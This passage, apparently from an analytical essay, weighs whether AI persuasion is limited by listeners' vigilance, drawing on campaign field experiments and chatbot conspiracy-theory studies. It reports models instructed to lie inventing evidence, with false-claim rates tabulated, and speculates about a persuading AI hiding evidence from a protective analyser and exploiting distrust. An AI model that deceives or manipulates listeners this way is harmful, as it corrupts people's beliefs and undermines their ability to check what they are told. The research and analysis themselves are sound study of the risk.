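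Listeners check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the argument for it is sound, and whether the speaker is competent and honest. Mercier mentions experiments with trick puzzles in which most people confidently give a wrong answer but change their minds quite easily when they hear a good argument. He thinks people judge plausible news they can't verify mainly by its source. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that people are honest largely because their listeners are on guard.

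Wiblin, the interviewer, compared modern persuasion to junk food, which people didn't evolve to resist. Mercier replied that even overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But that figure also supports Wiblin's comparison, because people become overweight through small errors repeated every day, and a patient persuader could rely on small errors too.

Mercier also doubts that people fully believe everything they profess. Someone who sees their boss shredding documents, and has good evidence of a crime, usually keeps quiet for fear of losing their job or worse. But someone who tells everyone that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 doesn't seem afraid that the CIA will kill them for it. Their belief has little effect beyond talk. If many beliefs are like this, getting people to agree with a statement is much easier than getting them to act on it.

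### Mercier on AI

Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't worried about AI persuasion, though he added that he didn't know much about language models. His main reason was that attention is limited, so another thousand articles on a subject make no difference if nobody reads them. If an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, he expected that five people would read it and that they would probably have strong views already. He agreed with Wiblin's summary that persuasiveness levels off not far above that of the most charismatic people.

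But he expected much more from conversation than from books. He thought the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. He also thought that attitudes to gay marriage had changed partly because people kept discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. But he couldn't see how anyone could hold such conversations on a large scale.

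When a chatbot does the persuading, only the listener has to spare the time for a conversation. Mercier's argument about attention still implies a limit on how many people a persuader can reach, but not on how far it can shift the views of someone who is willing to talk.

### What campaign contact achieves

Election campaigns have strong reasons to persuade people but usually get little of their attention. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, home visits and advertising in American elections. Their best guess was that contact in the last two months before a general election changed the choice of one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate the evidence allowed was one in 175.

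The researchers then added nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to people's homes. The canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and explained the candidates' records on it. On average, these visits also had no effect on how people voted. Inattention can't explain this result, because the voters had talked to a canvasser face to face. A rival campaign couldn't have cancelled out the effect in the randomised studies either, because it had no way of knowing which voters had been visited.

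Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by then voters have already heard and remembered all the information they care about, and most of them decide by party label. Contact had clear effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. It also worked in general elections when campaigns contacted voters months ahead and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded before election day.

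These results are strong evidence that the listener ceiling depends on the setting, since Working America's canvassers had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary and almost none in the last weeks of the 2016 general election. They are weaker evidence that the ceiling is low everywhere, because Kalla and Broockman leave open the possibility of campaigns finding better messages.

They also found an exception, in which searching for responsive voters helped. Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find groups of voters who responded to its visits, then concentrated on those groups. According to Kalla and Broockman's own summary (2017), this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. The persuadable voters had been hard to identify in advance, and in some elections the method found none.

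Chatbots can influence voters' opinions too. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Americans who talked to an AI about the 2024 presidential race changed their views of the candidates only slightly.

### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

If listeners are good at checking what they hear, an AI should be less able to convince them of falsehoods than of truths. Earlier experiments had shown that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues tested whether an AI could persuade people in either direction, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the AI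 to argue for or against the theory. In every experiment but the third, its instructions allowed it to lie.

The next table shows how many points belief moved. The study had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something else.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Share of false claims when arguing for it |
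|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so listeners who tracked the truth well should have moved much further toward disbelief than toward belief. But when GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about equally persuasive in both directions. After it supplied some invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft.

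A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to mislead people. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

Arguing for the truth did produce more large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for the truth also had more effect when participants wrote a social media post and said whether they would share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after the AI argued for it, and that rise could be due to chance.

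Mercier's distinction between professing a belief and acting on it may explain part of this difference. People seem more careful with a claim when their reputation depends on it than when they are moving a slider. However, nobody published the posts. AI persuasion can also change real behaviour, since it raised donations in the contest with professional fundraisers.

The experiments tested a fairly easy kind of persuasion. Participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and in the first experiment their average belief was 55 before the AI wrote anything. Under the formal bounds, even a perfectly rational listener has little protection against a falsehood that already seems about as likely as not. An AI might be much less successful with someone who starts out 98% sure the theory is false.

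### Whether listeners respond to truth or to its appearance

The AI made about 35 claims per conversation, and nobody can check that many while chatting. Costello and colleagues conclude that people respond to statements that look like facts, whether or not they are true.

The third experiment shows another way that truth can limit persuasion. When GPT-4o had to use accurate claims, it was as persuasive as before when arguing against conspiracy theories but lost almost two thirds of its effect when arguing for them. One reason is that it failed to support the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the other way. In the remaining conversations, its effect was still about a third smaller than that of the standard model. Listeners were no better able to check its claims than before, but the AI had less evidence to offer,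 because good true evidence for a false theory is scarce.

Even in the quarter of the standard model's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as across all its conversations. Facts can mislead when the speaker leaves out the context, as in the example of the biased coin reporter.

Stafford thinks it is good news that facts persuade. If AI persuades mainly with evidence and argument, he reasons, then no special wording can persuade by itself, and people who argue for the truth have an advantage in the long run. He writes that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and that this didn't let them persuade just anyone of just anything. In a later post that Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes, he argues that persuasion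 is ultimately limited by "what can reasonably be claimed about reality".

This is a good argument about an AI that sticks to the facts. It is weaker for one that makes them up, because GPT-4o's listeners gave it no less credit for invented evidence. Stafford's answer is that people will stop trusting models that lie to them. For that to happen, they have to catch the lies. Suppose an AI makes 37 claims in a conversation, 11 of them false, and the listener has a 2% chance of catching each false one. The chance of catching at least one is

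1 − 0.98¹¹ = 20%.

After ten such conversations, the chance of being caught at least once is 89%. Someone who lies to a stranger once will therefore usually go undetected, but a daily companion that lies at this rate will almost certainly be caught. Discovering one lie may or may not end the listener's trust. A companion that misleads only by selecting true facts could avoid this risk altogether.

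### Cues that a chatbot doesn't give

Another possibility is that chatbots don't set off people's defences in the first place. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) starts from the cues listeners use to judge a human speaker. For example, someone who talks fluently about tax law has usually studied it. Someone who spends an hour helping a stranger probably cares about them, and a salesman who does so is likely to reveal what he wants in return.

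A chatbot is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. It is patient without effort, and it earns no commission. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't show what they would show in a person. On this account, vigilance means looking for reasons to doubt, so listeners believe a speaker by default if it gives them few.

Maynard says nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. Some indirect evidence supports it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political view when they believed an AI had written the message. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. An earlier study found that an AI persuades less when people know it intends to persuade them. Maynard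 expects this, along with more resistance from people who know the subject or are comparing several sources.

The contests with expert persuaders provide some evidence that an AI's manner alone doesn't greatly lower listeners' resistance. When the AI had to write at a debater's length and speed, it was still fluent and patient, but it only tied with the coached debaters. If its manner alone had a large effect, it should have kept some of its lead. Knowing that the speaker is a machine could still have an effect, because the researchers hadn't told participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

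Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, since they use AI more and are better at finding reasons for whatever they have come to believe. But in the conspiracy experiments, more educated people and frequent AI users were slightly harder to persuade.

### Refusing to listen

If people can learn to resist, effects measured today may not last. The simplest way to adapt is to stop changing their minds in response to clever arguments. Scott Alexander calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" and considers it a reasonable policy for people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a given field. If the case for a false theory would sound just as convincing to them as the case for a true one, a convincing case is no evidence that the theory is true.

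Mercier and Wiblin expect something similar if AI makes misleading content much more common. They think people would change their minds less often, because anyone who can't judge a message can always keep the opinion they already have.

This protection has a price. Suppose a listener gains G from accepting a true claim and loses L from accepting a false one, and a share q of the arguments that would convince them are for true claims. Listening is worthwhile when q × G is greater than (1 − q) × L, which means when

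q > L / (G + L).

If a true belief does an amount of good G and a false one does three times as much harm, the listener should refuse to listen unless at least 75% of the convincing arguments are for true claims. If the share is 90%, a listener who refuses loses an average of 0.9G − 0.1 × 3G, or 0.6G, for every convincing argument ignored. Mercier thinks people already lose more by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. People who refuse vaccines, for instance, have heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it.

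General distrust can help a persuader. Mercier thinks Russian propaganda about the invasion of Ukraine succeeded mostly by stopping foreign media from changing Russians' minds. He also says that German propagandists in the Second World War tried to discredit the BBC once Germans no longer believed German broadcasts. An AI that had already won someone's trust would likewise benefit if that person stopped listening to everyone else.

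### Hearing the other side

Listeners who hear both sides may be able to resist persuasion without becoming more suspicious. Kalla and Broockman cite experiments on framing, in which a persuader changes opinions by emphasising one aspect of an issue. When people also heard competing arguments, the effects shrank and often disappeared.

Costello and colleagues came close to testing this with AI. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2, ending almost 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended up at 10%.

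The second AI had an advantage because participants knew the first had lied, and because the second had the facts to support it and spoke last. The correction also came within minutes, so the result doesn't show how easily one could undo a belief that someone had held for months and repeated to friends.

If the effects of opposing persuaders simply add up, two equally good AIs would cancel each other out. By the earlier estimates, an AI that makes twice as many claims as its rival would gain only 1.4 to 2.6 points, and an AI facing a coached debater would have a net effect of about 4 points instead of 14. A rival could therefore remove most of a persuader's effect even if the listener were no harder to persuade.

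The listener has to hear the rival, though. The Fox viewers in the CNN experiment mostly went back to their usual channel. People also choose their chatbots, and someone who likes one AI's opinions has little reason to ask another AI.

### An AI on the listener's side

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants listeners to have an AI defender with them all the time. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he writes that a super-persuader should have to face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf". It would run on the person's device and serve only that person. He mentions a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, that already scans messages on users' phones. He also wants people to get their information from more varied sources.

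An analyser might not need to be as capable as the persuader. In the earlier trial example, an analyser could undo the lawyer's work by telling the juror about witnesses C and D. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o corrected the effects of its own lies. But an analyser can't mention a witness it has never heard of, and a persuading AI that controls what the analyser and the listener see could keep the evidence from both.

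Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult, especially on the short timeline of *AI 2027*. He thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the important decisions, many of whom are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

The replies to Buterin on LessWrong were mostly about whether the defence would exist in time. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, pointed out that in one of the story's two endings nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. By the time someone could build a trustworthy analyser, the leading AI might already be working to undermine them. Another commenter argued that the defensive tools would come from AIs on the persuader's side. In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI.

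These replies are all consistent with a loyal analyser being helpful. They depend on one group of disloyal AIs being far ahead of all others, and Kokotajlo agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defence. Without such a lead, people could choose among analysers from competing developers, and a persuader would have to deceive or corrupt all of those analysers.

### The race between new tricks and wary listeners

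Listeners may also adapt too slowly. Maynard notes that people learned to be sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, whereas a company with an AI persuader could test a new approach on thousands of people in a day. The public can learn to recognise a trick only after it has fooled some people and they have noticed.

The formula for repeated contact also describes this race. Suppose each new trick is worth 2 points at first and loses half its effect every year as people learn to recognise it. A human campaign that finds one such trick a year never gets above

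2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 points.

An AI that finds one new trick a month would approach 36 points, because only about 6% of each trick's effect fades before the next one arrives. If listeners learned fast enough to halve a trick's effect every month, the AI would be back at 4 points. The total effect depends on how fast the persuader finds new tricks compared with how fast listeners learn.

Researchers haven't measured either speed. Frequent AI users were more resistant in the conspiracy experiments, which may be an early sign of learning, but they could also differ from other people in ways unrelated to experience. The calculation also favors the AI by assuming that learning to spot one trick gives people no protection against the next, and that a search with diminishing returns can keep finding equally good tricks every month.
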